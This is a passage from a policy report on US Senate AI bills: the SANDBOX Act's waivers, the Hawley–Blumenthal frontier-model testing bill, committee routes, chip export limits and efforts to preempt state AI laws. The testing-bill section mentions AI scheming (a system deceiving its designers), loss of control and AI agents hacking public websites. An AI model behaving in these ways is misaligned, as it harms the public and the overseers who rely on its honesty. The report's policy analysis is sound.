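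| Source of the testing requirement | Could the program waive it? |
|---|---|
| A statute that itself requires the tests | No, but it could waive regulations that set the details |
| A regulation that a statute tells an agency to write | Yes |
| A regulation that an agency writes under its existing powers | Yes |
| An executive order | Not the order, but it could waive agency rules that carry it out |
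| An agency's order to one company | Probably not |

The second row matters most for frontier-risk bills. AI changes quickly, so a sponsor has good reason to let an agency decide which tests to require and which models to cover. But under the SANDBOX Act, tests set by an agency could be waived. Congress could prevent this with a sentence exempting the new rules from the program, but the sponsor would have to know to ask for it and have the votes to keep it.

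An agency defending such a rule would have trouble fitting the danger into the bill's three categories of risk. None of them mentions catastrophe or national security. A health and safety risk must also be "likely" to cause harm. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, but the disaster would not be likely in the ordinary sense. A foreign government could also steal the model's weights without directly injuring anyone or physically damaging a consumer's property.

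The agency could argue that it may consider risks outside the three categories, because the bill requires its written decision to list the foreseeable risks, "including" those three. But the bill's instruction to weigh benefits against risks mentions only those three, and a company could use this on appeal.

Sandboxes also work best when a regulator can stop the test and limit the damage. If a company published a model's weights under a two-year waiver, people could keep using their copies after the waiver ended. The bill says tests should take place "on a limited basis" but sets no limit on the number of users. Utah's office is less willing to test a product when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, but the SANDBOX Act has no equivalent principle.

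### Whether the government needed a new law

The Trump administration could do much of this without Congress. In September 2025, soon after Cruz introduced the bill, OSTP asked the public which federal rules were holding back AI. Agencies had already begun to remove some. Kraus notes that the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took AI guidance off their websites within a month of Trump's order to review Biden's AI policies. Trump also told agencies to plan to revoke ten regulations for each new one.

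Agencies can also choose not to enforce a rule, and Utah's prescription pilots depend partly on this. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene. In December 2025 the FDA announced its own pilot, TEMPO, in which it would relax enforcement of some requirements for selected digital health devices.

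Some agencies also have formal powers to grant exemptions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can exempt up to 2,500 of a manufacturer's vehicles a year from safety standards, and in June 2025 it promised faster decisions for self-driving cars.

The SANDBOX Act has advantages over informal non-enforcement that its critics underrated. A company that relies on an agency's restraint takes a risk, because a later administration could enforce the rule. The Act would give the company a written agreement and legal protection for as long as the waiver lasted. The public would also learn more than it usually does when an agency quietly stops enforcing a rule, since the company would have to warn consumers and OSTP would have to report any harm to Congress.

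The SANDBOX Act would make the most difference where Congress had ordered a rule and the responsible agency wanted to keep it. The administration can't lawfully repeal such a rule on its own, and an agency that supports it is unlikely to stop enforcing it voluntarily. Under the Act, the White House could suspend the rule anyway, one company at a time or for a whole industry.

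## Which AI bills moved in the Senate, and through which committees

Senators from both parties introduced dozens of AI bills in 2025 and 2026, and Cruz's committee received some of the most important ones. Some AI bills did better in committees that Cruz did not chair. The Judiciary Committee advanced bills to protect children and victims of sexual deepfakes. But bills that would put general duties or liability on AI developers stalled in three committees, which suggests that Cruz was only part of the reason they stalled.

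### Ten bills and their committees

The table covers ten prominent bills through September 2026. Only the Take It Down Act had become law by early August, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

| Bill | Main purpose | Lead sponsors | Committee | Furthest stage and route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (S. 146) | Make platforms remove nonconsensual intimate images | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Commerce | Law since May 2025; the Senate passed it by unanimous consent |
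| DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837) | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Durbin (D) | Judiciary | Passed the Senate by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026 |
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Ban AI companions for minors | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Judiciary | Reported to the full Senate in May 2026 after a 22–0 committee vote |
| "Jawboning" bill | Let people sue over government pressure on speech | Cruz (R), Wyden (D) | Commerce | Approved in committee, 18–10, on September 16, 2026 |
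| GAIN AI Act (S. 3150) | Give American buyers priority for advanced chips | Banks (R) | Banking | In the Senate's 2025 defense bill, but not in the final law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) | Require licenses to export advanced chips | Banks (R) | Banking | In the defense bill for fiscal 2027, still pending |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Make developers submit frontier models for testing | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Commerce | No reported committee vote |
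| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Let people sue AI companies over harmful products | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Judiciary | No reported committee vote |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Protect AI workers who report dangers | Grassley (R) | HELP | No reported committee vote |
| SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) | Waive federal regulations for AI products | Cruz (R) | Commerce | No reported committee vote |

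Four of the ten bills in the table went to Commerce, three to Judiciary, two to Banking and one to HELP. These shares don't represent Senate AI bills in general, because the table over-represents well-known bills. Estimating the overall shares would require a full list of the Senate's AI bills, a consistent rule for what counts as one, and each bill's committee referral. Steptoe's tracker isn't enough for this because the firm selects bills by topic and doesn't list their committees.

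A bill's subject predicts its progress better than its committee does. All three bills on sexual deepfakes or children's chatbots advanced, one from Commerce and two from Judiciary. The testing, liability and whistleblower bills would each have constrained AI companies more generally, and none got a reported vote in committee. But ten bills are too few to prove much, and a committee chair may still have been decisive for any one of them.

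### What the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Senate's main frontier-risk bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025. It would create a Department of Energy testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold Biden's executive order used for its reporting rules.

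The department would have to open the program within 90 days of enactment. Every developer of a covered system would have to take part and, on request, give the department whatever it needed, which could include the system's code, training data and weights. Developers could not sell a system, release it (even as open source) or give outsiders access to it until they had met these duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

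The tests would collect data on how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition includes loss of control, the risk that foreign adversaries or terrorists turn a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives its designers or operators. It also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, and such erosion would be much harder to test for. Expert teams would attack the systems as sophisticated criminals might, and independent evaluators would assess them where feasible.

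The bill would require developers to take part in the tests, but not to get a good result. The department would report the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them, but the developer could apparently release the system anyway. So the bill would not require the kind of government approval that Cruz and Altman argued against at the May 2025 hearing. A slow testing program might still delay releases, because the bill is unclear about whether developers comply by enrolling or only by completing the tests.

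The bill would require the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent framework to Congress within 360 days of enactment, including licensing requirements and proposals for monitoring AI hardware. The department would also prepare options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill names nationalization as one possibility. Congress would need to pass another law to adopt any of these proposals. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

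The bill's ban on releasing systems has no grace period, so it would apply from the day of enactment, even though the program might not open for another 90 days. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Until then, any equally dangerous models built with less computing power would escape testing. The bill also has no clause on how the department must protect the weights it collects, although the testing would be classified. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) pointed out that the bill provides no new funding.

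### What happened to it

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, although the Department of Energy would run the program. Marsha Blackburn, who chairs a Commerce subcommittee, cosponsored it in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News wrote that she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition could still stop it.

Her support did little to advance the bill. In June, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the original referral as the latest action. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, citing incidents in which AI agents had hacked public websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the letter soon after current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees publicly warned of existential risks from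 their companies' products. By then, nearly a year after the referral, Commerce had held no hearing on the bill and had no reported markup.

On September 30, Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents in the Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs, which officially covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Blumenthal urged his colleagues there to support the testing bill. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety group Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations while companies develop AI systems and use them internally. The bill would partly achieve this. Its ban covers only systems that leave the developer's custody, but a developer would have to join the program once it took steps to begin a training run.

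The hearing publicized the bill, but the subcommittee could not report it because the Senate had referred it to Commerce. The hearing also showed that Cruz was not the only obstacle, since Hawley's Republican colleagues mostly stayed closer to Trump's position than to Hawley's. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the need to keep up with China, although Ashley Moody of Florida asked witnesses about transparency and incident reporting.

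### The Judiciary Committee

Hawley and Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI LEAD Act on the same day as the testing bill. The two bills had the same Republican sponsor but went to different committees.

The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, so people could bring product liability claims against companies whose systems harmed them, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* explains that the bill would create a federal right to sue. Steptoe notes that the claims could reach companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it.

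Both sponsors of the developer liability bill sit on the Judiciary Committee, whose schedule Cruz did not control. BillTrack50 records no action on the bill after its referral on September 29, 2025. A friendlier committee was evidently not enough to get it a vote, though the comparison is imperfect because Durbin's party was in the minority and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, set the committee's agenda.

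The committee acted much faster on children's use of chatbots. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. Senator Hawley's office wrote in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents whose children had died or harmed themselves attended the markup on April 30, 2026.

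The committee approved the bill 22–0. Cruz is one of its 22 members, so he evidently supported the bill. Hawley told Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, that it had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The reported text of the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* lists cosponsors ranging from Mike Lee, a conservative Republican from Utah, to Chris Murphy, a liberal Democrat from Connecticut. The committee reported the bill to the full Senate on May 11, but Steptoe's August tracker does not show it passing there.

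Cruz introduced his own chatbot bill, the CHATBOT Act, in 2026. According to Steptoe's summary, children would need a family account to use AI chatbots, and teenagers would need a parent's consent. These rules are lighter than the GUARD Act's ban on AI companions but would still put new duties on AI companies. Although Cruz favored light-touch regulation, he was more open to rules protecting children than to rules on testing frontier models.

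Durbin's DEFIANCE Act advanced further in the Senate than the GUARD Act. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in January 2026, with no objection from Cruz or any other senator. The bill would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue people who knowingly make, distribute or solicit them.

Cruz could still block some bills that avoided Commerce, since he did not need to be a committee chair to do so. On September 30, 2026, he blocked a bill by Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

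### A whistleblower bill in another chair's committee

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is better evidence that referrals matter. Its lead sponsor, Grassley, chairs the Judiciary Committee and could have scheduled the bill himself if the Senate had sent it there. But the bill would prohibit employers from retaliating against workers, and labor falls under the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The text of S. 1792 shows that the Senate referred it to HELP in May 2025, with three Democrats and two other Republicans as original cosponsors.

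Grassley then needed the help of Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chaired the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) wrote in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Congress was still considering whistleblower proposals in August 2026.

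The bill addresses a gap in whistleblower law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but an AI company may be doing something dangerous that no law yet prohibits. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in company equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

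Cassidy may have opposed the bill or just had other priorities. Even its sponsor, a senior Republican with his own committee, could not schedule a vote on it. This is the closest the Senate's record comes to a case where the choice of committee could have changed the outcome. Judiciary might well have approved the bill, though it would still have had to pass the full Senate and the House.

### Chip exports and the defense bill

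The Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls, but supporters of tighter limits on selling AI chips abroad tried to attach those limits to the annual defense bill, the NDAA.

Their first attempt was the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Companies seeking a license to export advanced AI chips to countries such as China would have had to certify that American buyers had priority, according to Steptoe. The Senate included it in its version of the NDAA in October 2025. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against it, and White House officials urged Congress to reject it. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill that December.

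Banks and his allies tried again in 2026 with a stronger bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. Steptoe wrote in June that it would require export licenses for certain advanced chips. The bill would also block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell models to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200, which the United States still allowed Nvidia to sell in China case by case.

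Lawmakers added the act to the NDAA in July, and Nvidia and AMD lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Democrats pressed Trump for the opposite in September, when he met China's president, Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the NDAA and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

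Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the Banking Committee, first signaled support for adding the chip measures to the defense bill on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. As of December 4, Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

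This is good evidence that a committee's jurisdiction matters even when a bill bypasses the committee. Scott's committee did not write the NDAA, but congressional leaders still sought his agreement before adding material from its field. If they did the same for Cruz, he could keep a frontier-risk bill out of the NDAA as well as off his own committee's schedule.

The chip measures had other advantages over the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Both parties want to limit China's military power, and lawmakers were tightening existing export controls. The argument that America must stay ahead of China also supports the chip measures, whereas Republicans often use it against domestic AI regulation.

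### Other reasons why bills stalled

Most bills fail no matter who chairs the committee. In recent Congresses, only about 1 to 2 percent of bills have become law on their own, although Congress adds the text of many others to larger bills. The stalled AI bills are therefore not surprising. Cruz's refusal to schedule a bill would be the decisive cause of its failure only if the bill could otherwise have passed.

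The Hawley–Blumenthal bill probably could not have passed the Senate even if Commerce had approved it. With all 47 Democrats in favor, it would still have needed 13 Republicans to overcome a filibuster, including 11 besides Hawley and Blackburn. The two bills in the table that passed the Senate on their own did so by unanimous consent, but a mandatory testing program would almost certainly have drawn an objection. A Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, as Belmore (2026) reported on October 1 in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

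Republican leaders gave little sign that they would make time for a contested AI bill. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said in mid-September that he saw no solution far enough along for a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The article reported that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. Cruz said his committee was working on a possible AI markup but asked whether it could "get bipartisan agreement". Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

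Trump could also have vetoed a testing bill, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, could have kept it off the House floor. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a "hoax" in September 2026 and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump had, however, signed the Take It Down Act, which the first lady had promoted.

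The president's influence is hard to separate from Cruz's because the two mostly wanted the same thing. If a chair already opposes new duties for AI companies, a bill imposing them stalls whether or not the White House pressures him. The whistleblower bill is a partial exception. Trump had not made a public issue of it, so its failure to move is easier to attribute to its committee or to the ordinary difficulty of getting a chair's attention.

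Sponsors' choices also complicate the comparison between committees. Hawley and Blumenthal put criminal penalties in the GUARD Act, which gave the Senate a good reason to refer it to Judiciary, where both sit. The liability bill Hawley announced in September 2026 would apply hacking penalties to AI companies and users, so it would probably go there too. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, joined Banks on a bill to let AI companies share information about security risks, and jointly delay dangerous models, without breaking antitrust law. Judiciary usually handles antitrust as well.

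These sponsors may simply have chosen the legal tools they thought best. But if some of them wrote bills to avoid Commerce, Cruz influenced the Senate's AI legislation in a way that wouldn't show up in a count of stalled bills. He could have led senators to rely on lawsuits and criminal penalties instead of proposing federal testing and licensing. Lawsuits and penalties are weaker tools against a catastrophe, because courts mostly act after the harm has happened.

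### Cruz's own bills in his own committee

Cruz could advance a controversial bill when he wanted to. On September 16, 2026, the Commerce Committee approved his bill with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, on "jawboning", or officials pressuring companies to suppress speech. The bill would let people sue federal agencies or employees who used coercion to alter or remove their speech, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). It would also require the government to publish a database of its communications with broadcasters, online platforms and AI providers.

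Both parties had reasons to support the bill. Republicans often complain about federal officials' conversations with social media companies about COVID-19 and the 2020 election, and Democrats have objected to the Federal Communications Commission chair's threats to revoke broadcast licenses. The committee approved the bill 18–10, with three Democrats, Schatz, Markey and Jacky Rosen of Nevada, joining the Republicans.

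Cantwell thought the bill could interfere with AI safety work. The bill exempts communications that are part of an investigation or enforcement under federal law, but the country has no federal AI standards to enforce. She said an Energy Department employee could be sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. Cruz disagreed with her reading. A simple request might not count as coercion, though the exchange could still end up in the public database.

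Her amendment would have removed the references to AI providers and the database, among other changes. The committee rejected it 15–13, but Cruz promised to work with her on how the bill applied to AI. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, said Cruz had also committed to schedule Schmitt's own bill on jawboning for the next markup.

Cruz's SANDBOX Act did not get that far. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* still listed the bill as only proposed in a copy collected in February 2026. Cruz does not appear to have held a committee vote on it by the end of September, a year after its introduction.

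Cruz could probably have won a committee vote on the SANDBOX Act. Republicans held 15 of the committee's 28 seats, so he needed no Democrats if his own side stayed together. But he would have needed at least seven Democrats on the floor, and a bill that let the White House overrule independent agencies offered them little. A party-line committee vote would have used up time and made the bill look more partisan.

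The SANDBOX Act may also have gone without a vote because Cruz was holding it for a larger AI package, in which Democrats might accept waivers in return for something they wanted. He also had less reason to hurry because the administration was removing and relaxing some rules on its own.

The bill's first year shows that a committee chair can block legislation more easily than pass it. Cruz could stall the Hawley–Blumenthal bill alone, but his own bill needed a coalition, which he could not build just by controlling the committee's schedule.

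## The renewed attempts to override state AI laws, September 2025 to June 2026

In September 2025, days after introducing the SANDBOX Act, Cruz said at a Politico conference that the moratorium on state AI laws was "not at all dead", despite the 99–1 vote against it in July. He also said that Senate rules staff had cleared his language for use in later bills, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. But the clearance covered only the version tied to new broadband money, and it mattered only for another reconciliation bill because any other bill would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

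Over the next nine months, supporters of preemption tried the annual defense bill, then an executive order, and finally a bargain with House Democrats.

### New state laws on frontier models

Meanwhile, states had passed more AI laws that a federal override could block. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

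New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

These laws are modest. SB 53 sets no minimum quality for what developers publish. Bullock, one of the two lawyers who analyzed the 2025 moratorium for the Institute for Law & AI, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones document that describes its safety practices in general terms. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

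The White House objected mainly to who was making the rules. Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser on AI, said at the same conference that "we don't want California to set the rules for AI across the country." The new laws gave AI safety groups much more to lose from preemption. In July 2025 preemption had threatened two pending bills on frontier models, but by the end of the year it threatened the only binding American rules on catastrophic risk from those models.

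### The defense bill of 2025

On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders wanted to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the NDAA. Trump endorsed the idea the next day. He wrote that Congress should put a single federal standard in the defense bill or pass it separately, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

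Lawmakers hoped to finish the NDAA that same week, but two days after Scalise's announcement his colleagues had still not released any text. On November 19, Transformer posted a draft executive order, which showed that the White House was preparing to act alone while Trump was asking Congress to act. Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025) reports that the order would have had the Commerce Department restrict broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws.

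Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat on Cruz's committee, called the House proposal a "poison pill", a provision that could cause the bill containing it to fail. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that the proposal had nothing to do with defense. He also noticed that neither Majority Leader Thune nor Speaker Johnson had said much in its favor.

On December 2, Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the NDAA, saying it wasn't the "best place" for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed the defeat to Scalise and Cruz repeating July's mistake of pushing for preemption without a meaningful federal standard. This had united child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders against them.

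The Senate's rules probably mattered too, since the NDAA, unlike the reconciliation bill, needed Democratic votes. Republican leaders had little reason to risk the NDAA for a measure that had divided their own party.

Transformer also saw signs that the industry was lowering its demands. Nathan Leamer runs a group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Toward the end of the fight, he endorsed a federal framework that, in Transformer's view, would have seemed too expansive six months earlier. Transformer concluded that preemption without a federal substitute was "dead in the water". That was a fair assessment of Congress's position, but Trump could make the next attempt without Congress.

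### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, nine days after Scalise conceded. Cruz stood beside him in the Oval Office, along with Commerce Secretary Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order printed in the Federal Register, sets a policy of "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and tells federal officials to act against state laws that conflict with it. It singles out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which according to the order may force AI models to produce false results.

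| Who must act | What the order told them to do | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | No list appears to have come out |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states with listed laws | March 11, 2026 | No guidance by the end of September |
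| All agencies | Consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None | No sign by June that the administration had withheld money |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list | The clock starts only when the list comes out |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1, and still a proposal in late November |
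| Two White House advisers | Recommend legislation that overrides conflicting state laws | None | Published on March 20 |

The order could not cancel any state law. A president can direct federal officials, but only the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and regulations that Congress has authorized can override state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress overrode state laws. It describes a longer route for the task force, in which the Commerce Department refers a state law, the Justice Department sues, and a court blocks the law. Under the order, however, the task force can also challenge laws that the Commerce Department has not referred, though it still needs a court to block them.

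The order's funding provisions had a similar weakness. They covered the BEAD broadband program's "non-deployment" funds, which states would not spend on building networks. Congress had attached no AI condition to that money, and the Senate had rejected one in July 2025. The order told the Commerce Department to withhold the funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and nobody has yet tested that limit in court.

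### The lawsuits

The Justice Department first used its new policy in Colorado. xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026, and the department moved to join the suit later that month. Proskauer thought this was the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law (*Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026). The department did not tell reporters whether the task force was responsible for the motion, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

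The order had suggested arguing that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. In Colorado, the Justice Department instead relied on the Equal Protection Clause, objecting that the law made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex, yet exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity. This argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not deal with discrimination. The order's First Amendment theory might fit them, since it directed the Commerce Department to list laws that unconstitutionally compel disclosures, and both laws consist largely of disclosure rules.

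On May 14, before any court had ruled on the Colorado case, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement for the law, based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration got much of what it wanted without winning in court. It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed, because Colorado's legislators had been trying to amend or delay the law before xAI sued.

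The FTC (2026) still used Colorado's law as its main example when it proposed its policy statement on July 1, nearly seven weeks after Polis signed the law's replacement. The commission argues that when a state makes a company alter a model's truthful answers, it requires the company to deceive consumers, which federal law prohibits. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is also not binding by itself, so a company that relied on it would still have to persuade a judge.

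In August the Justice Department backed xAI against another state, filing in support of the company's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. A federal judge was considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children. It also put the administration against a state law aimed at much the same harm as Cruz's Take It Down Act. The order tells the president's advisers not to propose preempting child safety laws, but that limit applies only to their advice to Congress, not to lawsuits.

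### The threat to broadband money

The broadband provision affected state legislatures before it had any legal force. About $21 billion of BEAD money was left after states planned their networks, roughly 40 times the amount in the last version of Cruz's moratorium. In March the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, postponed its guidance on how states could use the money and which states might be ineligible. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding, State AI* (2026) reported that the agency wanted more time to review comments.

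States therefore had to guess what counted as an "onerous" law. Some Missouri lawmakers hesitated to advance an AI bill because they feared losing access to $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) reported in May that AI bills in Louisiana stopped moving after a similar threat from the White House.

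Both states have Republican legislatures. Larger Democratic states mostly ignored the threat, as critics of Cruz's moratorium had expected in 2025. The Illinois legislature passed a frontier safety bill almost unanimously that spring. It resembled the California and New York laws but also required developers to hire an independent auditor. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent."

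Despite the order, state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to an analyst quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). The bills tended to be narrower, such as rules for children's chatbots, which passed in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as well as in Democratic states. The Associated Press attributes this shift partly to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills, so the order was at most one cause.

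The uncertainty eventually annoyed senators from both parties. In early September, NTIA said it would spend part of the $21 billion on connecting homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. It left other uses to later guidance, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The next day it said that guidance would not come soon, Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. At the end of the month, six senators wrote to Lutnick asking for the guidance. Two of the six were Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, according to Keith (2026) in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

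Much of this happened because the department had not published its list of onerous laws, on which both the funding condition and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline depend. In March two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, had asked for the list to include the RAISE Act, which they thought made New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global. Listing the act would have risked a lawsuit from the state and a public argument over whether safety reports are too much to ask of the largest AI companies. By not publishing a list, the department avoided both and kept some of the deterrent effect.

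### The White House recommendations

The administration conceded in the order that it needed Congress. It asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft legislation that would override state AI laws except on three subjects: child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' purchase and use of AI.

The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt conflicting state laws, and for legislation to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

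Cruz had no formal part in writing the recommendations, but they resembled the framework he had published six months earlier. Both covered preemption, free speech and the protection of children, though his five pillars did not include intellectual property. He had said in September 2025 that he was coordinating with the White House on preemption. Because his committee had jurisdiction over most of the subjects in the recommendations, his role after March 20 would be to turn them into a bill. He would also need to find at least seven Democrats to vote for it.

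The recommendations offered those Democrats more than the moratorium had, because they paired preemption with federal protections for children and creators, which Blackburn had wanted Congress to pass first. But many of the Democrats and safety groups who opposed preemption wanted to impose duties on the companies that build frontier models, and a promise of minimal burdens might not persuade them.

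### The Great American AI Act

The first detailed proposal came from the House, where Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had championed the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. She wrote that she was persuaded by Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

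On June 4 they and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for comment before introducing a bill. Its 45 sections included some on schools, labor statistics and research computing, but the main bargain was between preemption and safety rules.

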